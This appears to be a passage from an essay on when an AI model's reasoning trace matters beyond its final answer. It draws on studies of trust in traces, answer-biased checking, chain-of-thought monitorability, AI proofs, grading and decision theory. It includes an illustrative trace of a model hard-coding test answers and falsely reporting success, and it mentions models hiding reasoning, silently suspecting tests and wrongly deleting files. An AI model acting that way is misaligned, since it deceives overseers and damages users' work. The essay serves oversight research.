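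Whether Ben *knows* the answer depends on what happened inside the model. If the model really got 10 from 11 and 1, he is like someone who reads the correct time from a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief is justified, but it is correct by luck. If the model calculated correctly and then wrote a bad account of the calculation, his belief came from a process that was working properly, and a reliabilist can say that he knows the answer.

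Ann and Ben also illustrate the *basing relation*, which connects a belief to the grounds on which someone holds it. Having good grounds isn't enough if the belief rests on something else. The hopeful patient had good evidence in her doctor's statistics but didn't base her belief on them. Ann may know the model's record as well as Ben does, but if she believes the answer because of the 11 and the 1, the record doesn't make her belief well founded.

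### Do models act on the reasons they give?

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the basing relation to the models themselves. In his experiments, a model repeatedly proposed a change to a computer system and explained why the change should help. He recorded whether performance improved and whether the measurements changed as the explanation predicted. One task was to make compiled programs run faster, and the other was to choose settings for training a neural network.

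| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that fitted the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Faster programs | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network settings | 60% | 90% |

On one program, the model predicted that a change would help by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor fetches data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the other task, the model correctly identified that a new training method had made training unstable. It then limited the size of the updates, but the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

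If the two percentages for faster programs cover the same attempts, at least 31% of the changes (72 − 41) succeeded despite a wrong explanation. A successful action is therefore weak evidence that its explanation is correct. The training task shows that a correct explanation doesn't guarantee a successful action either. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that two tasks show only that such mismatches are possible, not how common they are.

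He also draws a stronger conclusion, that the model's actions were not based on its explanations and that it therefore lacks understanding. His measurements don't support this, because they test whether an explanation is true, not whether it led to the action. Someone who takes an umbrella because she misread the forecast is still acting on her belief about the weather. The model may have chosen the first change because it predicted fewer cache misses. Limiting the updates was a natural response to unstable training, so that action seems to have followed from the diagnosis even though it didn't work. To test whether an explanation led to an action, one would have to alter the explanation and see whether the action changed, as in the experiments that edit traces.

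His claim that the successes on the first task were a matter of luck faces a similar difficulty. He suggests they came from rules of thumb in the training data that work. But if a model regularly succeeds because it has absorbed good rules of thumb, a reliabilist would call that a reliable process. The model's mistaken explanation makes it harder to tell where the rules will stop working, but it doesn't make the successes accidental.

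### Experts who explain themselves badly

People often misreport their own reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed extensive evidence of this. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave the pair's position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't.

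The stockings were identical, so no choice was correct, and the experiment shows only that explanations can be wrong. But experts can also explain their decisions wrongly and still be good at their work. The doctor who gives her student a muddled explanation still deserves trust if her diagnoses are nearly always right. Holding a model to a higher standard might seem unfair.

The comparison is fair for explanations a model writes after answering, but less apt for traces. The doctor's explanation comes after her diagnosis and can't have affected it, while a trace comes before the answer and is part of the text from which the model computes it. A mistake in a trace may therefore have influenced the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues draw the same distinction, and cite Nisbett and Wilson for the view that people's after-the-fact explanations serve to teach or persuade and may reveal little about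 how they decided.

Doctors also tend to know some of their own limits. Chacón Sartori points out that a doctor who can diagnose a disease but not treat it can refer the patient, while the model in his experiments kept recommending changes with the same confidence whether or not they were likely to work. We also have a fair idea of which cases doctors find hard. A model's failures can be much harder to predict, as with the model that solved complicated mazes but failed on grids with hardly any walls. We can therefore infer less from a model's good record about how it will handle its next unusual case than we could from a doctor's.

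### What a trace does to its readers

Even if a trace is an unreliable guide to how the model reached its answer, it might still help people judge whether the answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Few of the participants could solve the problems themselves. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

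One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, and arguments both for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
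| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers than those who saw no explanation, and about as many of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than four percentage points. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces make people more likely to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Kambhampati and colleagues repeat that conclusion when they warn against showing traces to users.

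Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of about seven points could easily be due to chance. The rise from 60.4% to 75.0% is harder to attribute to chance, but the results include no significance tests. Even with the trace, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the trace gave them little protection against error.

The study also has some evidence on how people respond to traces that seem bad. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and 36% when they said it had not. Their judgments were more often correct when they said the trace had not helped (67%, compared with 56%). Perhaps an unconvincing trace was a useful warning, but participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

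In an earlier experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check factual claims with a model's help. The participants relied too heavily on the model when its explanation was wrong, and seeing arguments on both sides reduced this overreliance. Neither experiment separated correct answers with sound explanations from those with unsound ones, so we don't know how often people reject a correct answer because its reasons are bad, or accept the answer and believe the reasons too.

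### Checking the reasons when the answer is known

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can check the reasoning behind an answer they already know is correct. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 examined all of them, including those that GPT-5.5 had written. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

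Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 24 had a correct answer despite an error, and 83 had a wrong answer. Solutions with an error reached the correct answer 22% of the time (24 of 107), compared with 65% for all solutions.

Of the 24 errors, eight were in explorations or were corrected later, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the result. Only two left the correct answer without a valid argument. One of these was in a solution to a question about how a mute changes a violin's resonance frequency. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The model answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude falls. If soundness concerns only the steps that an answer depends on, at most nine of the 154 correct answers, or about 6%, had unsound traces.

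Eight models then checked the solutions, with and without the correct answer. Their score was the average of two rates, the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of clean solutions they passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The mean was 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 with it. This looks like a large improvement in checking, but a program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every wrong final answer would score

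½ (83/107 + 130/130) ≈ 0.888.

Knowing the answer raised the rate at which checkers detected errors by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. For the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached a correct answer, the rate fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. There is therefore no evidence that knowing the answer helped checkers find errors in solutions with correct answers, though it may not have made them worse at it either.

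A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the answer affected how the checkers judged the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the checkers solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The checkers flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a checker had found the exact first error when given no answer. In 98 of those cases, it passed the solution when told that the wrong answer was correct. Claude Fable 5, the best checker when no answer was available, went from flagging 83% of these solutions to 19%.

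When the checkers were given a wrong answer labelled as correct, the share of error-free solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged solutions, they blamed a correct step in the middle.

Yeadon and colleagues note that it can be reasonable to take a trusted answer into account. In their data, 45% of all solutions contained an error, compared with 16% of those with correct answers. But a checker who uses the answer this way no longer gives an independent opinion of the reasoning. Answer keys can also be wrong, and the researchers judged 16 of the 99 they examined closely to be faulty. Anyone who needs the reasons to be good, such as a teacher or a journal referee, would do better to have a model check them before it sees the official answer. The experiment doesn't show whether human checkers have the same weakness.

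### What overseers need from a trace

People who oversee AI systems want to know more than whether an answer is correct, because a system might reach a correct answer by cheating or do something harmful on the way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict the properties of a system's behaviour that matter to its overseers. The monitor, typically another model, may see the system's trace, its actions or both.

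A trace can be informative in this sense without being sound. Suppose a model that is supposed to repair a program writes:

> I can't get this function to work. The tests use only three inputs, so I'll store those three answers. That solves the task.

The last sentence is false, so the trace is unsound, but an overseer still learns exactly what the model did. A flawless derivation of 10 pens would not tell the overseer that the model had taken the answer from a file it was not supposed to open. Overseers need traces that disclose the model's methods and aims, and this requirement is closer to faithfulness than to soundness. They can tolerate some omissions if the trace improves their predictions.

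One argument for monitoring traces is that present models can't do very long calculations without writing something down, as the work on opaque serial depth suggests. OpenAI adds that reinforcement learning selects traces that help the model reach a rewarded answer, so they should contain thinking that matters to the result. These arguments support the claim that traces are useful to the model, but the experiments with dots and swapped maze traces showed that a useful trace need not be readable. Researchers therefore have to measure whether people can learn anything from real traces.

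OpenAI did this with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some changed the model's situation and tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace why its behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few possible solution methods and tested whether the monitor could identify the one used. A third group tested whether it could predict a property of the result, such as whether the model had earned its reward by cheating. One of the scores is

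G² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor catches) × (share of cases without it that the monitor passes).

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and passes 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that wrote longer traces tended to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". There were exceptions, including a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low.

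Asking the model about its behaviour afterwards also helped, mostly because of what it wrote in its new trace, which revealed more than its replies to the user. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, adds that the evaluations could detect simple models that researchers had deliberately trained to write obscure traces.

Kambhampati and colleagues object to relying on traces in this way. They accept that some passages may be readable as reasoning, but suggest this is because models imitate how people write when solving problems. They argue that this readability may be accidental and could fade with further training for correct answers. They find it ironic that researchers now appeal to AI companies to keep traces readable.

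This objection is strongest against a user who takes a plausible trace as proof that the answer is correct. It is weaker against monitoring, because an overseer can use an accidental signal as long as tests show that it predicts behaviour. Such a signal can disappear, so the tests have to continue. OpenAI found no material decline in monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs, but said much larger runs might have a different effect. In a later post, OpenAI said it already monitors traces to detect misbehaviour in its models, aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on the traces, and will publish monitorability results for new models. This policy conflicts with Kambhampati and colleagues' advice to optimise traces for accuracy alone, because overseers could lose information if the traces stopped resembling language.

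Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites the decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported for Astra. Both developments add to the concern because they fit Kambhampati and colleagues' prediction that readable traces may not last, though they don't show that training for correct answers was the cause.

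Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. One such tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe, translates that activity into text. It consists of two copies of the model with different jobs. The first turns a list of internal values h into a description t, and the second tries to recover the values from the description alone:

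h → t → ĥ.

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers corroborated their audit findings with other methods.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, although they became more informative as training progressed. If the second copy can recover the internal values from a description, the description must contain information about them. But a person could still misread it, as they would misread the imagined model that writes 11 when it means 12. Lindsey writes that the concern about monitorability makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect internal activity.

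## Cases where answer and reasoning cannot be judged apart

A teacher can mark a numerical answer right and its working wrong, but when a question asks for a proof, the working is the answer, so a bad proof of a true theorem is a wrong answer. In other, less obvious cases, nobody can fully judge the answer without judging the reasoning, though in most of them the two can be judged separately at least in part.

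### Proofs and the search for them

Suppose a model is asked to show that 10 pens are left after 2 are removed from three boxes of four. It writes 11 − 1 = 10 in its trace, then answers, "Three boxes of four pens make 12 pens, and 12 − 2 = 10." This answer is correct even though the trace is unsound. If the model had used 11 − 1 = 10 in its answer, the answer would be wrong despite ending in the right number. When the task is to prove something, the proof in the answer must be sound, but the trace need not be.

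The share of correct answers with unsound steps depends on g, the probability that unsound steps end in a correct answer. When the answer is a proof and the steps being judged are the proof's own, both g and the share are 0 by definition, because a proof with an unsound step is incorrect even if its errors cancel out.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is a much larger example. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, holds roughly that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so they focus far less sharply at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), OpenAI's model produced a proof for all dimensions on 18 October 2026, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary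 equation.

A formal proof reduces an argument to steps so basic that a computer can check each one mechanically, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the steps, so Lean would accept the proof whether the auxiliary equation came from a careful argument, a false analogy or a lucky guess.

A search can even consist almost entirely of failures. Suppose a model writes 3,000 candidate proofs, each with a 0.1% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is

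1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A checker can pick out a sound proof, although about 99.9% of the candidates are wrong. The checker doesn't have to take part in the search. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the proof checker Lean had helped to produce OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem, Bubeck said that the model reasons like a human and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

Outsiders usually can't examine a model's search for a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders could still check the proofs, and some had faults. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Only 42% of the problems came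 with a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

Even a formal check covers only the statement written in Lean, which can differ from the one people had in mind. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so it accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who used this subtraction to formalise the pens puzzle could write a sound proof that a teacher with two pens who gives away three has none left, but the proof would answer a different question from the original puzzle.

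Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Such comparisons can be easy. For example, one result was that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch.

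A paper may also claim more than its formal version. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. The papers also conclude that there are infinitely many. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that this conclusion goes beyond the theorem Lean accepted.

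Mathematicians don't require written proofs to be perfect. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. People had relied on the classification for years, and this was reasonable because an expert could repair each error without changing the result. But a flawed proof must still be close to a sound one, which is a much stronger requirement than a correct final line.

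People also want to learn from proofs. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing result, describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. A proof can pass every check without showing readers why the auxiliary equation works or where else they could use it.

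### Legal reasons

Courts publish reasons for their decisions partly because later courts apply those reasons to new cases. Suppose a judge correctly rules that a tenant may stay, but reasons that landlords may never end a lease. A later court that applies this reasoning may rule against a landlord who should have won.

American law separates a result from the reasons for it in some settings but not others. An appeals court may generally uphold a lower court's decision that was right for the wrong reason. But in *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge a government agency's order by the agency's own grounds for it. If the law leaves a judgment to the agency, a court that supplied better reasons would be making that judgment itself.

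An agency that let a model decide claims would need to publish good reasons for its decisions as well as reach correct outcomes. Those reasons would also have to be the actual basis for the decisions, which is a requirement of faithfulness. When a model only drafts an opinion for a judge, it doesn't matter how the model came up with the reasons, because the judge can adopt or rewrite them.

### Correct answers from confused students

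A teacher sets a problem to find out whether a student understands a concept, so the answer matters mainly as evidence of the student's reasoning. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied what happens when a correct answer comes from faulty reasoning. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and making the result negative because the question contained negatives. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

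The researchers used 20,964 answers from a mathematics platform, each with a short explanation by the student. Human experts had labelled about 60% as correct with sound reasoning, 38% as wrong and 1.6% (343 answers) as correct with flawed reasoning. The researchers kept 61 of those 343 to test whether models could spot the flaw.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% of the 61 cases. T5-small, a much smaller model the researchers trained for the task, detected 57%. T5-small recognised wrong answers almost perfectly, so its difficulty was specific to bad reasoning behind correct answers. An exploratory analysis of the trained classifiers suggests why. The words of the answer influenced the verdict more than the words of the explanation when the classifiers missed a misconception, and less when they caught one.

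Gemini 3 Flash was also worse at finding reasoning errors when the final answer was right. On model-written solutions to competition mathematics, it found 83% of the errors when the final answer was right and 93.5% when it was wrong. The 84% from the main test is also uncertain by about ten points in each direction, because that test included only 61 students' answers.

Flawed reasoning behind correct answers is so rare that a detection rate of 84% may not be good enough for a classroom. About 16 of every 1,000 answers are such cases, and Gemini would detect 13 of them. It also wrongly flags a small fraction of the other 984, and Imran and Bulathwela estimate that this produces about four false alarms for every real detection.

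Their follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), borrows the distinction school examinations make between an *answer mark*, for the result, and a *method mark*, for how the student reached it. Models could also classify a correct answer as needing clarification when the explanation was too short to judge. With this option, Gemini 3 Flash detected 71% of the misconceptions and classed another 18% as unclear. Gemma 4 26B, a model with downloadable weights, detected 84% but wrongly flagged 18% of the sound answers, or about eight false alarms for each real detection. The researchers suggest that the software ask the student another question when a case is doubtful. A false alarm then does little harm, since explaining one's reasoning is good practice anyway.

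Better questions can also make answers informative again. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the misconceptions behind correct answers, because a common mistake happened to give the right result for their numbers. Asking for (−5) − (−8) instead would have exposed the mistake. In the earlier notation, a question writer can lower g by choosing different numbers, and if g is low enough, the answer mark is a good guide to the method mark.

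When a model teaches, the student learns the method in its explanation. A tutor that explains 16/64 = 1/4 by cancelling the 6s has given a correct answer but taught an invalid method. As with proofs, this applies only to the explanation the student reads, not to any reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

### Forecasts

Sometimes there is nothing to compare an answer with. Suppose one model studies a parliament's voting records and gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, while another outputs 70% because it always does. If the bill passes, it makes little sense to call 70% correct or incorrect, since the forecast allowed for either result.

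The usual way to grade a forecast f is the Brier score,

(f − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Both models score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the bill failed, both would have scored 0.49. A third model that declared the bill certain to pass, for no reason at all, would have scored a perfect 0.

The score works better on average. If events of some kind happen with probability p, the expected score of a forecast f is

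p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right reflects how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it without further information. The second term is the penalty for departing from p. We can't tell from a single result how large that penalty was.

A long series of forecasts can reveal it. Suppose that the careful model gives chances of 50%, 70% and 90% equally often, and that the events happen at those rates. Its average score is

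(0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.183.

The other model assigns a probability of 70% to every event. Since 70% of all the events happen, it is perfectly calibrated, but its average score is 0.21. The two models' average scores differ by about 0.027, and individual scores vary so much that it takes about 100 independent forecasts for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Collecting that many is practical for bills in parliament, but not for questions that come up once in a generation.

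Inspecting the reasoning instead can distinguish the two models after a single forecast, or even before the vote. A trace that cites the voting records accurately and draws sensible conclusions from them supports the 70% forecast. But the second model could write the same paragraph about voting records and then say 70% regardless. Inspection therefore requires a trace that is faithful as well as sound, and if nobody can establish that, evaluators have to go back to judging the models by their forecasts.

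### Ethical advice and the distant future

Models have improved steadily at coding and mathematics, where, as Quanta Magazine points out, code either runs or doesn't and a proof is either correct or not. This gives developers a clear training signal. An outcome reward needs a verifier, and ethical advice has no agreed verifier.

A woman asks whether to tell her brother that his business partner has lied to him, and two models advise her to tell him. One reasons that her brother is about to invest his savings and can't protect himself unless he knows. The other misreads her message and reasons as if the partner were already in prison. Judging whether their advice is good requires weighing the reasons for and against telling him, which is what the models should have done.

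An assessor who does this work may conclude that the second model gave good advice for a bad reason. The advice and the reasoning are therefore still separate, even though nobody can check the advice without reasoning for themselves. The reasons are also useful to the woman. If her brother decides not to invest after all, she can see from the first model's explanation that the case for telling him is weaker. She could not tell from the advice alone whether it still applied.

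Researchers can partly check ethical advice without reading a trace. They can ask questions whose answers nearly everyone accepts, since a model that gets those wrong is a poor guide to harder ones. They can also change a detail that ought to make no difference, such as the brother's name, and see whether the advice changes. These tests can expose bad advice, but a model might pass all of them and still advise badly on a question where thoughtful people disagree.

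Choices with very long-run effects are hard to assess for a different reason. There may be a plain fact about which of two sites would hold nuclear waste safely for 10,000 years, but nobody now alive will find out. Clifton and DiGiovanni's point about unobservable outcomes applies here, because there is no record of past successes to consult. People can still test the claims on which a recommendation rests, such as how fast the containers corrode and how groundwater moves through the rock. If the recommendation needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is

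0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Checking one of the claims in a laboratory raises that figure to about 81%. All of this examines the reasoning. The site may be the right choice even if one of the claims is false, but people today would have no good reason to choose it.

### When the trace does something

The argument that equal outputs have equal value assumed that U, the utility, depends only on the question and the final answer. If a model runs commands, sends emails or instructs other models before it answers, the utility has to cover the trace z as well:

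V(π) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_z Σ_y π(z | x) π(y | x, z) U(x, z, y).

Two systems that always give the same final answers can have very different values by this formula.

Suppose an assistant keeps a school's stock records and has to find out how many pens are left. It records a delivery of 11 pens when there were 12, records that the school gave away one pen when it gave away two, and reports that 10 are left. The report is correct, but both records are wrong. If the school later asks how many pens it has given away this year, the total will be one too low, even if whoever adds it up makes no mistake.

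The same errors in a hidden trace would have done no damage. Nwadike and colleagues count records of tool use as a form of externalised reasoning, meaning intermediate steps that an observer can inspect, check or reuse. Others can catch an error in a visible step, but they may also build on the error.

Actions also differ from statements in that a model can't simply take them back. It can withdraw a false 14 before using it, but if it deletes a folder and then writes "Wait, that was the wrong folder", the folder is still gone. If the rest of the work is flawless and the answer doesn't depend on the deletion, the trace still meets the definition of soundness. Soundness is therefore the wrong test for an action, which can't be true or false. An action should be judged by whether the model had permission, what the action did and whether anyone can undo it.

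The statements around an action still matter because they can lead to it. A model might delete a folder because it wrote "this folder contains only temporary files" without checking. Someone who reads that line in time can stop the command, which is one reason to monitor agents.

Outcome rewards are particularly risky for such systems, because a recipe like DeepSeek's would reward the deletion along with everything else in an output that ended correctly. A developer can subtract points for damage, but only for the kinds that the scoring program detects.

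Messages to other models raise a similar problem. If the stock assistant tells a purchasing assistant that the school received 11 pens, and a class of 12 needs one each, the purchasing assistant will order another pen. It has reasoned correctly from what it was told, but its evidence was part of the stock assistant's working.

A single model can also be in the position of that second assistant. On long tasks, models often keep notes or summaries and consult them hours later, when the original text is no longer available. Suppose a model writes 50 notes that later steps use, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error. The chance that at least one is wrong is

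1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

The answer to the current question may still be correct because it doesn't use the faulty note, but the note stays in the file for the next question.

These failures affect only the parts of a trace that do something or that someone uses again.

### Newcomb's problem

In some situations, other parties respond to the way a system decides. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor sets out two boxes, a transparent one with $1,000 in it and an opaque one. If she predicts that an agent will take only the opaque box, she puts $1,000,000 in it. If she predicts that the agent will take both, she leaves it empty. The agent then chooses. If she is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent does, taking one box brings an average of

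0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

while taking both brings 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the boxes are already settled, so it recommends taking both, which always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Functional decision theory recommends taking one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that this theory includes the agent's decision process in its causal model. Both the act and the prediction depend on that process, so the agent should choose the output that would have the best results overall. When only the act depends on the process, the two theories recommend the same act.

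Causal decision theorists might complain that the predictor is punishing them for their theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) answers by informally defining a problem as *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, since anyone who takes one box does well, even someone who takes it on a whim. It would be unfair if the predictor scanned an agent's brain and punished the agent for following causal decision theory.

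This notion marks the limits of the argument from equal outputs to equal value. In a fair problem the payoff is some function u(b) of the agent's behaviour b. If agents A and B behave in the same way, then

b_A = b_B, and so u(b_A) = u(b_B),

however differently they reason. In an unfair problem the payoff is u(b, l), where l is the program that the agent runs. Two agents can then behave identically and receive different payoffs because their programs differ. Bounded optimality has the same limitation, since its definition doesn't cover an environment that reads the program.

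Newcomb's problem can become unfair if the predictor is fallible. Suppose she predicts a model's choice by reading its trace on a practice question. Two models always take one box, but the first writes clear traces and the second writes garbled ones, so she predicts the first correctly 99% of the time and the second only 60% of the time. The first receives $990,000 on average and the second $600,000, although both make the same choice.

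### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. For example, each player might receive 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 points and the other receives nothing. When this game is played once and neither side can read the other's code, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does.

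If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, they each get 2 points. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such arrangements in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*.

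An opponent that reads a program's text can treat two programs differently even if they always make the same moves. Suppose program A consists of the instruction "cooperate", while program B calculates 3 × 4 − 2 and then cooperates. Against an opponent that cooperates only with the exact text of A, A gets 2 points and B gets 0.

That opponent is rather arbitrary, but a more sensible one can have the same effect. Suppose the opponent searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none within a limited time. It will quickly find a proof for A. If B cooperates only at the end of a long, complicated calculation, the opponent may run out of time and defect, even though B would have cooperated. In this case, a program benefits from having a procedure that others can follow. The procedure need not be sound in the sense of having true steps, since a program with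 a false comment next to a simple instruction would work equally well.

### Objections to the notion of fairness

*Functional Decision Theory* concedes that nobody has yet formalised fairness satisfactorily. The paper's case for the theory is that the theory appears to do better than its rivals on all fair problems, and that the paper offers no intuitively fair problem on which the theory loses. This argument relies heavily on intuition about which problems are fair.

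Causal decision theorists can dispute the central example. The predictor filled the boxes before the agent acted, so she responded to what the agent was like then, not to what it did later. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that Newcomb's problem shows only that if someone rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. On their view, the problem is no better a test of rationality than one that pays people for holding a particular theory. Defenders of functional decision theory can reply that the predictor cares only about how many boxes people take, not which theory they hold.

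Neither side can settle this by appealing to fairness, because each could define the word to suit its own theory. If a fair problem is one where payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do, predictions of behaviour are allowed, and functional decision theory has the advantage. If payoffs may depend only on the effects of the act itself, Newcomb's problem is excluded, and causal decision theory does well on the remaining problems. The definition would need support independent of the theory it favours.

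Another, more practical objection is that a system has to deal with the environments it actually meets, fair or not. Anyone who wants a procedure that is best everywhere has to restrict which environments count, because for any procedure there is a possible environment that punishes its use, but someone choosing a system for a particular job doesn't need to. If a hospital will use only models whose traces its doctors can follow, a developer who wants to sell to the hospital has a reason to produce such traces, whether or not the hospital ought to look only at the answers.

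Finally, the definition assumes that behaviour and procedure are clearly separate, but a reasoning trace can count as both. A mathematics examination might give one mark for the answer and one for the method. This is unfair if behaviour means only the final answer, since two candidates with the same answer can get different marks, but fair if behaviour includes everything the candidate writes down. On the second reading, however, two models that give the same answers with different traces have behaved differently, so we cannot infer from the definition whether they are equally valuable.
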